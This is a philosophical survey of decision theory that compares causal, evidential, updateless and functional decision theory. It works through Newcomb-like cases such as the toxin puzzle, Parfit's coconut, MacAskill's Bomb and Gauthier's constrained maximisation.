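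### "Don't Make Things Worse"

Garfinkel based his case for R_CDT over R_UDT on the principle that it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse, which he called "Don't Make Things Worse." Under R_UDT, someone who can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other should leave the $1,000. He also cited William MacAskill's Bomb case, in which the agent knowingly takes a box with a bomb in it. He thought this conflict with the principle was probably the main reason many philosophers find R_UDT implausible.

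The principle is less neutral than it sounds, because it doesn't say what "worse" is compared with. If it means worse than what the agent's other options would have caused, then even ordinary one-boxing definitely makes things worse, by $1,000, and no one-boxer will accept the principle. Its best support comes from the version with transparent boxes, where the agent knows exactly what she is giving up.

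Bensinger initially found the principle plausible but argued that a general policy of following it makes things worse. CDT tells an agent who is about to meet a predictor to rid herself of the principle. Once she adopts a successor that violates it, she has lost what made CDT attractive, so she might as well switch to UDT altogether. But CDT gives her a reason not to go that far. Switching would cost her $1,000 for every transparent box whose million depended on a scan made before the switch, and another $50 million if the blackmailer released his virus. A defender of UDT will reply that agents who reason like this are the ones who get blackmailed.

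Garfinkel answered that Bensinger had only shown again that R_CDT is self-effacing. He thought no criterion could both satisfy "Don't Make Things Worse" and avoid self-effacement. The transparent boxes case supports his view, at least for criteria that also require people to choose their dispositions by their effects. If such a criterion requires an agent to take both boxes when she sees them full, it also requires her, the day before the scan, to become someone who would not take both.

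Another participant suggested that there may then be no single correct criterion, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have every property people want from one. Garfinkel thought this was possible, but he preferred to keep the idea of a correct criterion and drop the requirement that it endorse itself. He tentatively thought R_CDT was the more plausible candidate, though he admitted that he had little support for this ranking besides intuition.

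Bensinger's reply also needs more than intuition. He objects to the policy of obeying "Don't Make Things Worse", but the principle is about acts. With a perfect predictor, turning down the clinic's offer would definitely leave the agent poorer, so the principle itself requires her to accept and become someone who will later violate it. That counts against the principle only if any act that comes from a policy it was rational to adopt must itself be rational.

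## Whether a good disposition makes the acts it produces rational

Bensinger's objection needs a principle that connects the way an agent is disposed to choose with the choices she then makes:

*If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.*

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, uses the name Inheritance Principle for the claim that acts inherit their rationality from the dispositions that produce them. If the principle is true, a woman who was rational to become a one-boxer before the scan is also rational to leave the $1,000 behind afterwards, and R_CDT is wrong about her choice. A believer in R_CDT can keep recommending one-boxing machines while calling their choices irrational if the principle is false.

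David Gauthier is the principle's best-known defender. He assumed that rational people maximise their own expected utility, and tried to show that they should keep their agreements even when they would gain more by breaking them.

### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Suppose help with the harvest is worth $1,000 to whoever receives it and costs the helper $300. If they help each other, each gains $700. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Once his crop is in, helping her would cost him $300 and bring him nothing. She can see this, and he is a poor liar, so she leaves him to harvest alone and neither gains anything.

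The farmer loses $700 because he is a *straightforward maximiser*, who always does what will be best for himself. A *constrained maximiser* does the same except that she keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep them too. Gauthier's argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was roughly this:

1. People are "translucent", so others can often tell whether they intend to keep their word.
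2. Constrained maximisers can therefore make agreements that nobody would make with a straightforward maximiser.
3. They gain more from these agreements than they lose by keeping them.
4. So it is rational to be a constrained maximiser.
5. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
6. So it is rational to keep such agreements, even when breaking them would be better for the agent.

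McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that this argument does not depend on Gauthier's views about which agreements are fair. Parfit grants the first four steps, which fit his own lie detector example, but rejects the fifth.

### The coconut

Parfit first asks *when* a disposition has to be useful. Gauthier began with this version of the principle:

(A) If someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on the disposition.

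Suppose you share a desert island with a man who has a bomb, and neither of you can hide your intentions. He makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so that he can enslave you by threatening to blow you both up. Your only escape is to become someone who always ignores threats, since he would then see no point in making them. You do this, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. According to (A), it is rational to refuse, even though you know that he will then kill you both.

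Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later moved to a weaker principle:

(B) If someone has reason to believe that she made her life go better by acquiring a disposition, it is rational for her to act on it.

This seems to allow you to hand over the coconut, because you now know that the change was a mistake. So Parfit alters the story so that ignoring threats once saved your life, because you would otherwise have obeyed an order that proved fatal. You are then still better off for having changed, and (B) implies that you should refuse and die. In case anyone thinks death is better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so you will soon be free if you give up the coconut.

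A disposition to ignore threats except when this would be disastrous may be less useful than one without exceptions, as Gauthier himself pointed out, so it is not clearly the more sensible choice. Parfit adds that if exceptions were allowed for threats, they would have to be allowed for promises too, and Gauthier's argument for keeping promises would fail.

Parfit suggests that Gauthier should retreat to this principle:

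(C) If someone has reason to believe that having a disposition makes her life go better, it is rational for her to act on that disposition.

Once the man has threatened you, being a threat-ignorer is disastrous, so (C) doesn't imply that you should refuse. But (C) also undermines the case for keeping promises. The farmer's trustworthiness was useful when he was asking for help. Now that his crop is in, he would do better to stop being trustworthy, if only for long enough to drive away, and under (C) he has no reason to stay. Trustworthiness might still be in his interests if he were negotiating another agreement at the same time, but Gauthier wanted to show that it is always rational to keep agreements like the farmer's.

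Gauthier could say that a trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, so it can't be true that she ought to break it. Parfit replies that you might also be unable to bring yourself to give up the coconut. That inability may excuse you from some criticism, but it doesn't make getting yourself killed rational.

Even (C) may count too many acts as rational. If the robber in Parfit's earlier example sees his victim take the drug and knows what it does, the victim gains nothing further by behaving madly. Yet (C) implies that it is rational for him to beat his children because he loves them, as long as being mad still benefits him. Limiting the principle to dispositions that work through deliberation would exclude this case, but Gauthier didn't do so, and said that the drugged man's acts were rational.

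### Kagan's dilemma

These cases are evidence against the principle, but Gauthier also had arguments for it. In his original argument, he started from the self-interest theory and claimed that people would be better off if they replaced it with his own view, on which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent. The self-interest theory therefore recommends believing Gauthier's view, and he concluded that his view was correct. Shelly Kagan raised an objection in a letter to Parfit:

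1. The self-interest theory and Gauthier's view are incompatible.
2. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view is false.
3. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations are no evidence for Gauthier's view.
4. So either way, the fact that the self-interest theory recommends believing Gauthier's view does not support that view.

The same reasoning shows that nobody can establish R_UDT, or any other rival of R_CDT, by pointing out that R_CDT recommends adopting it. But the dilemma doesn't refute Bensinger's claim that a theory's failure to endorse itself counts against the theory, because he can make that claim without trusting R_CDT's advice.

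Gauthier later gave an argument that the dilemma doesn't rule out, because it doesn't start from the self-interest theory. He argued that people should accept his view because they would do better if they did. Parfit answers, as he did about self-effacing theories, that a useful belief need not be true, which Gauthier had already conceded. Parfit adds that one belief about rationality could benefit some people and the opposite belief could benefit others, though the two could not both be true.

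Gauthier gave a further argument about nuclear deterrence. He thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate if this intention would prevent an attack, and that someone who accepts such a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit defends Lewis by arguing that the policy doesn't require the acts. He thinks all the benefits come from the intention, and the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects." This seems right about an agent who has already got what she wanted. But an agent who knows that she will have no reason to act may be unable to form the intention.

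### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a case of this kind that involves no promises or threats. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist or to give yourself an extra incentive to drink, such as by paying a hitman to kill you if you don't.

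The million dollars is harder to get than it looks. It gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind, you don't now intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't simply choose their intentions. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so those reasons limit it much as evidence limits a belief.

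Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, compares your position with that of a player in Newcomb's problem who wants to have a one-boxer's temperament and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament when it is time to choose.

If the Inheritance Principle is true, the puzzle is solved. It is rational to intend to drink, so it will be rational to drink, and once you see this you can form the intention. Gauthier accepts this solution. He points out that if the billionaire allowed it, you would gladly spend a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Making up your mind to drink would spare you that night. But on the couch you would have no decision to make in the morning. The example shows that it is worth a lot to ensure that you will drink, but leaves open whether you should drink if you are free not to.

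*Assure and Threaten* also contains a deeper argument. Parfit, who finished his own paper the year Gauthier's appeared, does not discuss it. Gauthier thinks his opponents treat acts too much like beliefs. A belief is true or false however the believer reasoned, so a method of forming beliefs is good if it tends to lead to true ones. Gauthier thinks acts have no comparable independent standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it leads her to do and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. Gauthier applies his criterion of rightness to procedures and derives the rightness of acts from it.

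He thinks people should carry out a commitment only if they expect to end up better off than if they had made no commitment. The farmer should help his neighbour, because $700 is better than nothing, and you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But if you promise to meet a friend and then remember that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break your promise.

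This test led Gauthier to withdraw his defence of deterrence. Someone who carries out a failed threat normally ends up worse off than if she had never made it. A general policy of making threats can still pass the test, as when a firm gains overall by always retaliating against competitors who cut prices. But no rational agent could sincerely threaten something so disastrous that she would lose more by carrying it out than she had gained from her policy.

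The test has trouble with the coconut case, however. If ignoring threats once saved your life, you will have lived longer with that policy than without it, even if you die today, so the test seems to require you to refuse, as (B) did. Gauthier allows that people can reasonably change their minds when circumstances differ from what they expected. The arrival of a rescue party might qualify, but he defers the details.

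The test also does not ensure that rational people never lose by being rational. In another of Gauthier's examples, an exchange of help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to you and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to help whatever happens has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than harvesting alone. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise will leave you with 0 instead of 5, so by Gauthier's test you should break it. The only promise you can sincerely make is therefore to help if you are lucky. Your neighbour values that promise at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and she can get 9 by working alone, so she declines. Gauthier suggests that a general policy of giving such assurances may solve the problem, but he admits that no account of deliberation can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will look best from every point in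 time.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen offers a different way to defend drinking the toxin. His 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* contrasts two kinds of chooser. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she expects to abandon. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan available and carries it out because she has adopted it. Unlike Meacham's cohesive decision theory, resolute choice requires her to have actually made the plan.

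In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of the book, McClennen argues that sophisticated choosers will sometimes pay someone else to act for them, although they would do better, however things turned out, by acting themselves. The agent who pays a clinic $100 to make her a one-boxer has a similar problem. If she could resolve today to take one box tomorrow, and stick to it, she would save the $100.

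Resolute choice is the best reply to Parfit, because it doesn't rely on blind habit. The book chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that a plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she carries it out. By coordinating her choices over time, she saves resources that she values at both times. She can therefore give a reason for what she does, unlike the drugged man, who is in the grip of a disposition.

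But it is unclear what makes a plan defensible at the later time. If she only has to be better off than if she had never made the plan, she should drink the toxin, but she may also have to die for a coconut. If carrying out the plan has to be better than abandoning it, she need not die for the coconut, but she should not drink the toxin either. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues similarly against treating a past intention as a reason to drink. The intention was meant to serve her interests, and when the time comes to drink, she will serve them better by not drinking.

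Resolute choice is easier to defend when the benefits of the plan are still to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case from Warren Quinn in which a man wears a device that runs an electric current through him. He is offered $10,000 each week to turn it up one setting, and he can never permanently turn it down again. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are excruciating. If he has planned to stop at a tolerable setting, he has a good reason to do so, since he will be just as tempted next week if he goes on. In the toxin case, by contrast, you already have any benefit the plan can bring by the time you decide whether to drink.

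Someone who rejects the Inheritance Principle has to accept that rational people may lose the million because they foresee what they will have reason to do. Parfit accepts this, and compares it with a case in which someone rewards crazy reasoning, which would make such reasoning profitable but not rational. Gauthier agrees that being rational in one's *beliefs* can leave one worse off in this way. His defence of the principle therefore depends on his claim that acts, unlike beliefs, have no standard of rationality apart from how people arrive at them.

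Darwall traces the dispute to two kinds of theory. Parfit uses the self-interest theory's single aim to assess acts and dispositions separately, so he has no reason to expect the verdicts to match. Gauthier needs a theory that works out which acts are rational from an ideal of the rational person, as Kant did in ethics. But Gauthier also picks out the rational person's dispositions by how much they benefit her. If benefit makes a disposition rational, he has to explain why it can't also be used to judge drinking the toxin, which only makes her ill.

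## The charge that functional decision theory assesses procedures rather than acts

Functional decision theory (FDT) closely resembles Gauthier's proposal that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. Wolfgang Schwarz noted this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post that draws on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. The resemblance is clearer in how Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT than in its formula, which ranks the outputs an agent could give in the problem she faces. Their main argument is that people who follow FDT do better than people who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT). The philosopher William MacAskill objected that this is an argument about decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness.

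### MacAskill's argument

The argument of MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is roughly this:

1. The main argument for FDT is that it gets agents more utility than CDT or EDT.
2. In its most common form, this means that agents who follow FDT get more utility over their lives.
3. How much utility agents get by following a theory shows how good the theory is as a decision procedure.
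4. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts.
5. So the argument compares FDT's merits as a procedure with theories of a different kind, and doesn't show that FDT is right about which acts are rational.

MacAskill supports the second step with quotations from Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide books about the correct theory from their children. Parfit would not find this strange, since he thought a true theory could be self-effacing. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by an agent's average winnings when she faces the same problem repeatedly, or by how she would have done if she had observed something different. MacAskill thinks none of these measures helps FDT much.

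His argument weakens the case for FDT, but he goes too far when he says that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". He uses the term *evaluative focal point* for the kind of thing a theory assesses, and he reads FDT as assessing procedures directly and acts only by whether they conform to the best procedure. Hooker's rule consequentialism likewise assesses acts by whether they conform to the best rules, but it is still a rival to act utilitarianism because the two theories disagree about whether the employee who left work early should lie to her boss. FDT and CDT are rivals in the same way, since they disagree about whether someone who sees two full boxes should take both. FDT's defenders lack a reason to think that an act is rational because it comes from a successful procedure. The Inheritance Principle would provide one, but it is controversial.

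MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. The best procedure depends on what the world is like, and if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his daughter followed some other theory. He would want her to follow EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer. One of his readers pointed out that this is a mistake, because her decision theory doesn't affect whether she has the gene.

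Yudkowsky and Soares would dismiss the burnings as unfair. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind CDT recognises, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. FDT does better than its rivals in many fair problems only if "depends" is defined in a way tailored to FDT.

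MacAskill's other doubt is about computation. Like Dr. Jill, he couldn't finish the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT would require, so he nearly always follows rough rules. He thinks the best procedure for an agent to run will be messier than any of the three theories and will depend on the agent's computing power.

### Schwarz's engineer and the reluctant father

Schwarz approaches the claim that FDT agents do better through a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks that you should obviously pay. He takes FDT to recommend refusing, because the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people and would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses. (The blackmailer has to be very good indeed.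 If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then refusing has the higher expected value only if he is wrong less than about once in a million times.)

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. So he asks whether followers of FDT do better, and finds that the answer depends on how one measures success. Among people who are already facing blackmail, followers of CDT do far better, since they lose a dollar and followers of FDT lose everything. Among people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how likely people are to end up in these situations, because blackmailers rarely approach followers of FDT and predictors usually fill their boxes.

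He agrees that it makes sense to count such effects when they result from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should choose to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. But she might not choose FDT, even if nobody punishes people for following it, because she could change what the agent cares about instead of its decision rule. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and on CDT he is right to refuse. Two prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will both keep silent. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever arise in worlds like ours.

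This is a good reason not to settle the dispute by asking what to build. The engineer compares whole agents, including their values, but a theory of rational choice is supposed to determine what someone should do given her values.

Schwarz's *Procreation* case raises a different problem. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children is worth 20, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that his father's choice had a 90% chance of matching whatever FDT recommends. On FDT, he should compare:

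Have children: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18

Have no children: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

So he should have children. On CDT, his father's choice is in the past, so he should compare 20 with 100 and remain childless.

One reader replied that FDT still does better here because it makes the man more likely to exist. That is true if the comparison includes the sons who never exist, but among sons who exist, those who follow CDT are much happier. Schwarz said he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

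The case also complicates MacAskill's charge. The father was not predicting what his son would do, and giving the son a different way of choosing could not have influenced the father. An engineer who wanted the son to have a good life would not give him FDT. So FDT can't simply be the theory that an act is right if it comes from the best procedure to install.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and she must pay $100 to take it. The Left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would choose, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor's failure rate is 1 in 10²⁴. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the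 last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

Let $B be the loss that she would consider as bad as burning to death. Before the predictor has acted, the two policies are worth:

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (−$B) + (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $0 = −$B / 10²⁴

Take Right: −$100

Taking Left is the better policy if B is less than 10²⁶. If she thinks burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar. People accept much greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100. (If no amount of money would be as bad as burning to death, taking Right is the better policy.)

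Once she has read the note and can see the bomb, taking Left will cost her $B and taking Right will cost her $100. On CDT and EDT, she should take Right. On FDT, she should take Left as long as B is below 10²⁶, because if her decision function output Left, it would also have output Left in the simulation, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks that this violates one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory:

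*Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain which state the world is in, and certain how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most.*

He anticipates the reply that nobody is ever completely certain of such things, and says a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

Guaranteed Payoffs is close to Garfinkel's "Don't Make Things Worse" and has the same weakness. Several of MacAskill's readers pointed out that it forbids Parfit's traveller to pay once he reaches the city. Another reader, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, described a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor will pay you $2 if you win, but only if he predicts that you would pay him $1 if you lost, and nobody can force you to pay. Someone who pays her losses can expect to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Someone who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse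 to pay if she lost, so the predictor pays her nothing if she wins. This result is awkward, but like Bensinger's objection to Garfinkel's principle, it concerns the policy of obeying Guaranteed Payoffs, not the acts it requires.

FDT's verdict also looks worse because the agent burns to death, which isn't essential to the structure of the case. A reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. On FDT, someone who sees that Left carries the fine should still take it, and lose $900 more than she would by taking Right. This still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but it seems no stranger than leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box.

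### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, and FDT's verdict depends on this. If the simulated agent sees an empty box, she will take it because it's free, and the predictor will leave the real box empty unless the predictor makes an error. In that case, what the real agent would do on seeing a bomb has no influence on the prediction. So if the real agent does see a bomb, she should take Right, according to both UDT and CDT.

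MacAskill needs the other version, in which the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note. But then the agent can't tell whether she is the simulated one. If she is, taking Left can't hurt her and may save the real agent $100. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that her choice matters only if she is real, and take Right. One of MacAskill's readers argued that UDT can't give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world, and these don't specify which of several copies is "me". The reader thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who do seem to care about themselves in this way, but not as a theory for machines, which don't have to be made selfish.

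The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects this appeal to simulations in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows that she is real. However, if she can use this knowledge when she chooses, the simulation no longer accurately models how she chooses.

The simplest solution is to leave the simulation out. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, restates the case so that the predictor forecasts, by whatever means, what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The calculation for Bomb still holds, and the agent's choice still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs.

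### Expected utility by the prior

Abram Demski, who works on UDT and commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, thinks that there is a clear sense in which taking Left is optimal. He treats FDT as a loose name for a family of theories and UDT as the clearest example. On UDT, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P₀(π ↪ o) × U(o)

where P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent has observed anything in it. The comparison of −$B / 10²⁴ with −$100 used this measure.

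MacAskill remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this standard, and he argued that the standard gives silly results. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus sandwiches, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, but you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answered, as Meacham did about his own theory, that a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose that your prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, and that eating your favourite is worth 1 and eating the other 0. By that prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.7, always choosing hummus is worth 0.3, and choosing whichever you turn out to like is worth 1. So if you learn that you prefer hummus, on UDT you should choose it after all. In ordinary cases like this one, following the best policy gives the same result as maximising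 expected utility by your present beliefs. The two methods give different results in Bomb because the contents of the box depend on how the agent would respond to seeing them.

To make the standard precise, Demski uses single-player game trees, which show every choice the player might face and every chance event. UDT requires the strategy with the highest expected value at the start of the tree. CDT in effect also requires the strategy to be the best from every later point, however unlikely the player is to reach it. These trees can't represent a predictor who punishes people for how they reason, so Demski doesn't need a separate definition of a fair problem.

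This answers MacAskill's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares never say clearly what "more utility" means. It also partly answers his point that the best procedure depends on the world, because the tree and its probabilities specify the world for which a strategy is best. But it gives a believer in R_CDT no reason to accept the standard. She can agree that a policy of taking Left has the highest prior value and still deny that prior value is what matters once she can see the bomb.

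Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and complains that making it was irrational. The comparison explains why a good policy can have a terrible result, but the gambler can no longer avoid the loss, whereas the agent can still save her life for $100. She is more like someone who has lost the coin bet and hasn't yet paid.

Demski also holds that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, because that account supplies the prior. MacAskill provides one by giving the predictor's failure rate. People outside thought experiments seldom have such an account. A man who receives a blackmail letter may have no idea how the blackmailer chose him, and he would need a way to choose a prior before he could apply the standard.

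Some defenders of FDT stress that almost nobody who follows it would ever see the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog gives a case that this reply does not address. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and then simulates you to find out whether you will painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. He is 99.9% accurate, and wakes you only if he predicts that you will cut it off. Suppose that being awake is worth $10,000,000 to you and keeping your leg is worth $1,000,000. Using the prior probabilities, a policy of cutting off your leg has an expected value of 0.999 × $9,000,000 = $8,991,000, and a policy of keeping it has an expected value of 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000. So on FDT you should cut off your leg, even though you have already been awake for thirty years.

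Nearly everyone who follows FDT in this case will lose a leg, so its defenders can't blame the loss on an unlikely error. They can say instead that nearly everyone who would have refused is still asleep. The case has the same structure as that of the traveller in the desert, with a leg in place of $1,000, and those who think it rational to pay the driver have to explain why this case is different. They could appeal to the traveller's promise or his debt of gratitude, but neither appears in the FDT formula.

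### Outputs and the steps that produce them

Bensinger answered differently in the 2019 discussion with Garfinkel, saying that he and his colleagues were concerned primarily with the criterion of rightness. FDT prescribes an output for each problem but doesn't restrict the steps that produce it, which is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares called it "functional" and not "algorithmic". Two programs that sort a list by different methods but always return the same result do equally well by this kind of standard.

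This is a good reply to MacAskill's point about rough rules. A traveller who pays the driver because his mother taught him to keep his promises has done what FDT requires, even if he has never heard of it. Demski similarly suggests that the theory's evaluative focal point could be the output of an algorithm for given inputs. One would then ask only which response to this problem is best, not which algorithm needs the fewest resources to run.

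The formula doesn't fit Bensinger's description very well. Under it, the agent considers what would follow if FDT(P, G) were *a*, where FDT(P, G) is the output of FDT itself. That makes sense if she runs FDT, but the traveller whose honesty the driver judged doesn't. Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT, and suggested that she might instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem. The standard could then apply to anyone. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also makes FDT sound like a procedure, since it introduces the theory by describing what FDT agents consider when they choose.

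Even if FDT is a criterion, Bensinger's reply doesn't answer the main part of MacAskill's charge, which concerns the evidence for FDT. The success of people who run FDT shows that it is a good procedure in some environments. Hooker, by contrast, defends his criterion by arguing that it fits what we already believe about right and wrong. FDT's defenders could likewise cite the case of the traveller in the desert, where many people think it rational to pay. But then they would also have to count Bomb against the theory, because most people think it irrational to take Left.

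### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Defenders of FDT were still answering its critics in 2025, when *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* was posted. Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in June 2026 with a critique. Much of it concerns whether FDT is well enough defined to recommend anything, but he also attacks the claim that its followers get more utility.

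One of his objections is that EDT sometimes does better. In the smoking lesion problem, he says, followers of EDT are less likely to smoke and so will be healthier on average. This repeats MacAskill's mistake about the gene. Followers of EDT also lose the pleasure of smoking.

His stronger objection is that the claim in effect assumes the Inheritance Principle. But defenders of CDT think a disposition to refuse blackmailers can be useful even though paying is rational once the blackmail has begun. He had already put this disagreement first in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of his earlier debate with Heighn, a defender of FDT.

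*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply published within days, compares Bomb to an attack by criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs the criminals money, so they attack only if they predict that the company will pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked. If the criminals misjudge it, it will lose its data, but the post argues that the policy is still good despite this loss. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy," it concludes, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct.

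Refusal looks more sensible in this comparison than in Bomb, because a real company will probably face other criminals, who may hear that it refused. The agent in Bomb is alone in the universe and no one will ever predict her again, so taking Left can't protect her from anything.

Schmied suggests that defenders of FDT might do better to accept MacAskill's remark about different games and present their subject as a theory of commitments, leaving the word "rational" to their critics. A reader of Schmied's post rejected this because they thought the meaning of "rational" matters more than making FDT's recommendations palatable. MacAskill would apply the word both to acts and to the choice of what sort of person to be, using CDT to assess each separately.

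## Whether judging acts and procedures separately removes the conflict

MacAskill's proposal is an instance of what he calls *global expected utility theory* in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. On this view, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to characters, decision procedures and any other evaluative focal point. Global CDT is the version that measures expected utility causally.

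MacAskill's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get $2,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so under global CDT it is the right act. (MacAskill assumes that the other player would spend the money badly, so generosity is no reason to cooperate.) But if people can read each other's characters and cooperate only with cooperators, a cooperator will get $2,000 and a defector $1,000, so a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

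MacAskill also mentions that people may play repeatedly, and that those who have cooperated before may get more chances to do so. Both points concern the effects of particular acts, so they blur the contrast between judging acts and judging procedures. If cooperating today brings an invitation tomorrow worth more than $1,000, cooperating is the right act too. The two verdicts differ clearly only when others respond to a player's character independently of what she does.

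He rejects Parfit's label "rational irrationality" for this combination, arguing that no single thing is both rational and irrational, but Parfit had not claimed that anything was.

### Global consequentialism

The idea comes from ethics. MacAskill refers readers to Toby Ord's thesis *Beyond Action* (2009), which applies a consequentialist test to decision making, motivation and character as well as to acts. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith named the general position *global consequentialism* in 2000. Ord (2008) reports in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* that they held that, for any kind of thing, the right one is the best one, meaning the one that maximises value. Parfit's list of things to assess included the climate and the colour of our eyes, and Shelly Kagan's included sewer systems.

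Ord noticed that such claims are incomplete. A rule or a motive has no results until someone adopts, teaches or ridicules it, so one has to specify the *role* in which one is assessing it. For example, the best motives for Jane to have may not be the best ones for her to aspire to. One also has to specify the time. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition to have during the scan is a one-boxer's, but after the predictor has filled the boxes it is a two-boxer's. Global CDT therefore gives no single answer about which disposition is right.

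Another question is what the word "right" adds. Parfit and Kagan wrote of the *best* motives and kept "right" and "ought" for acts, whereas Pettit and Smith used "right" for everything. The blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009) points out that anyone who can rank outcomes can already say which motives or rules lead to good ones. Likewise, someone who accepts R_CDT could already say that a one-boxer's disposition is worth more before the scan. Global CDT goes further only if it implies that an agent *ought* to have that disposition.

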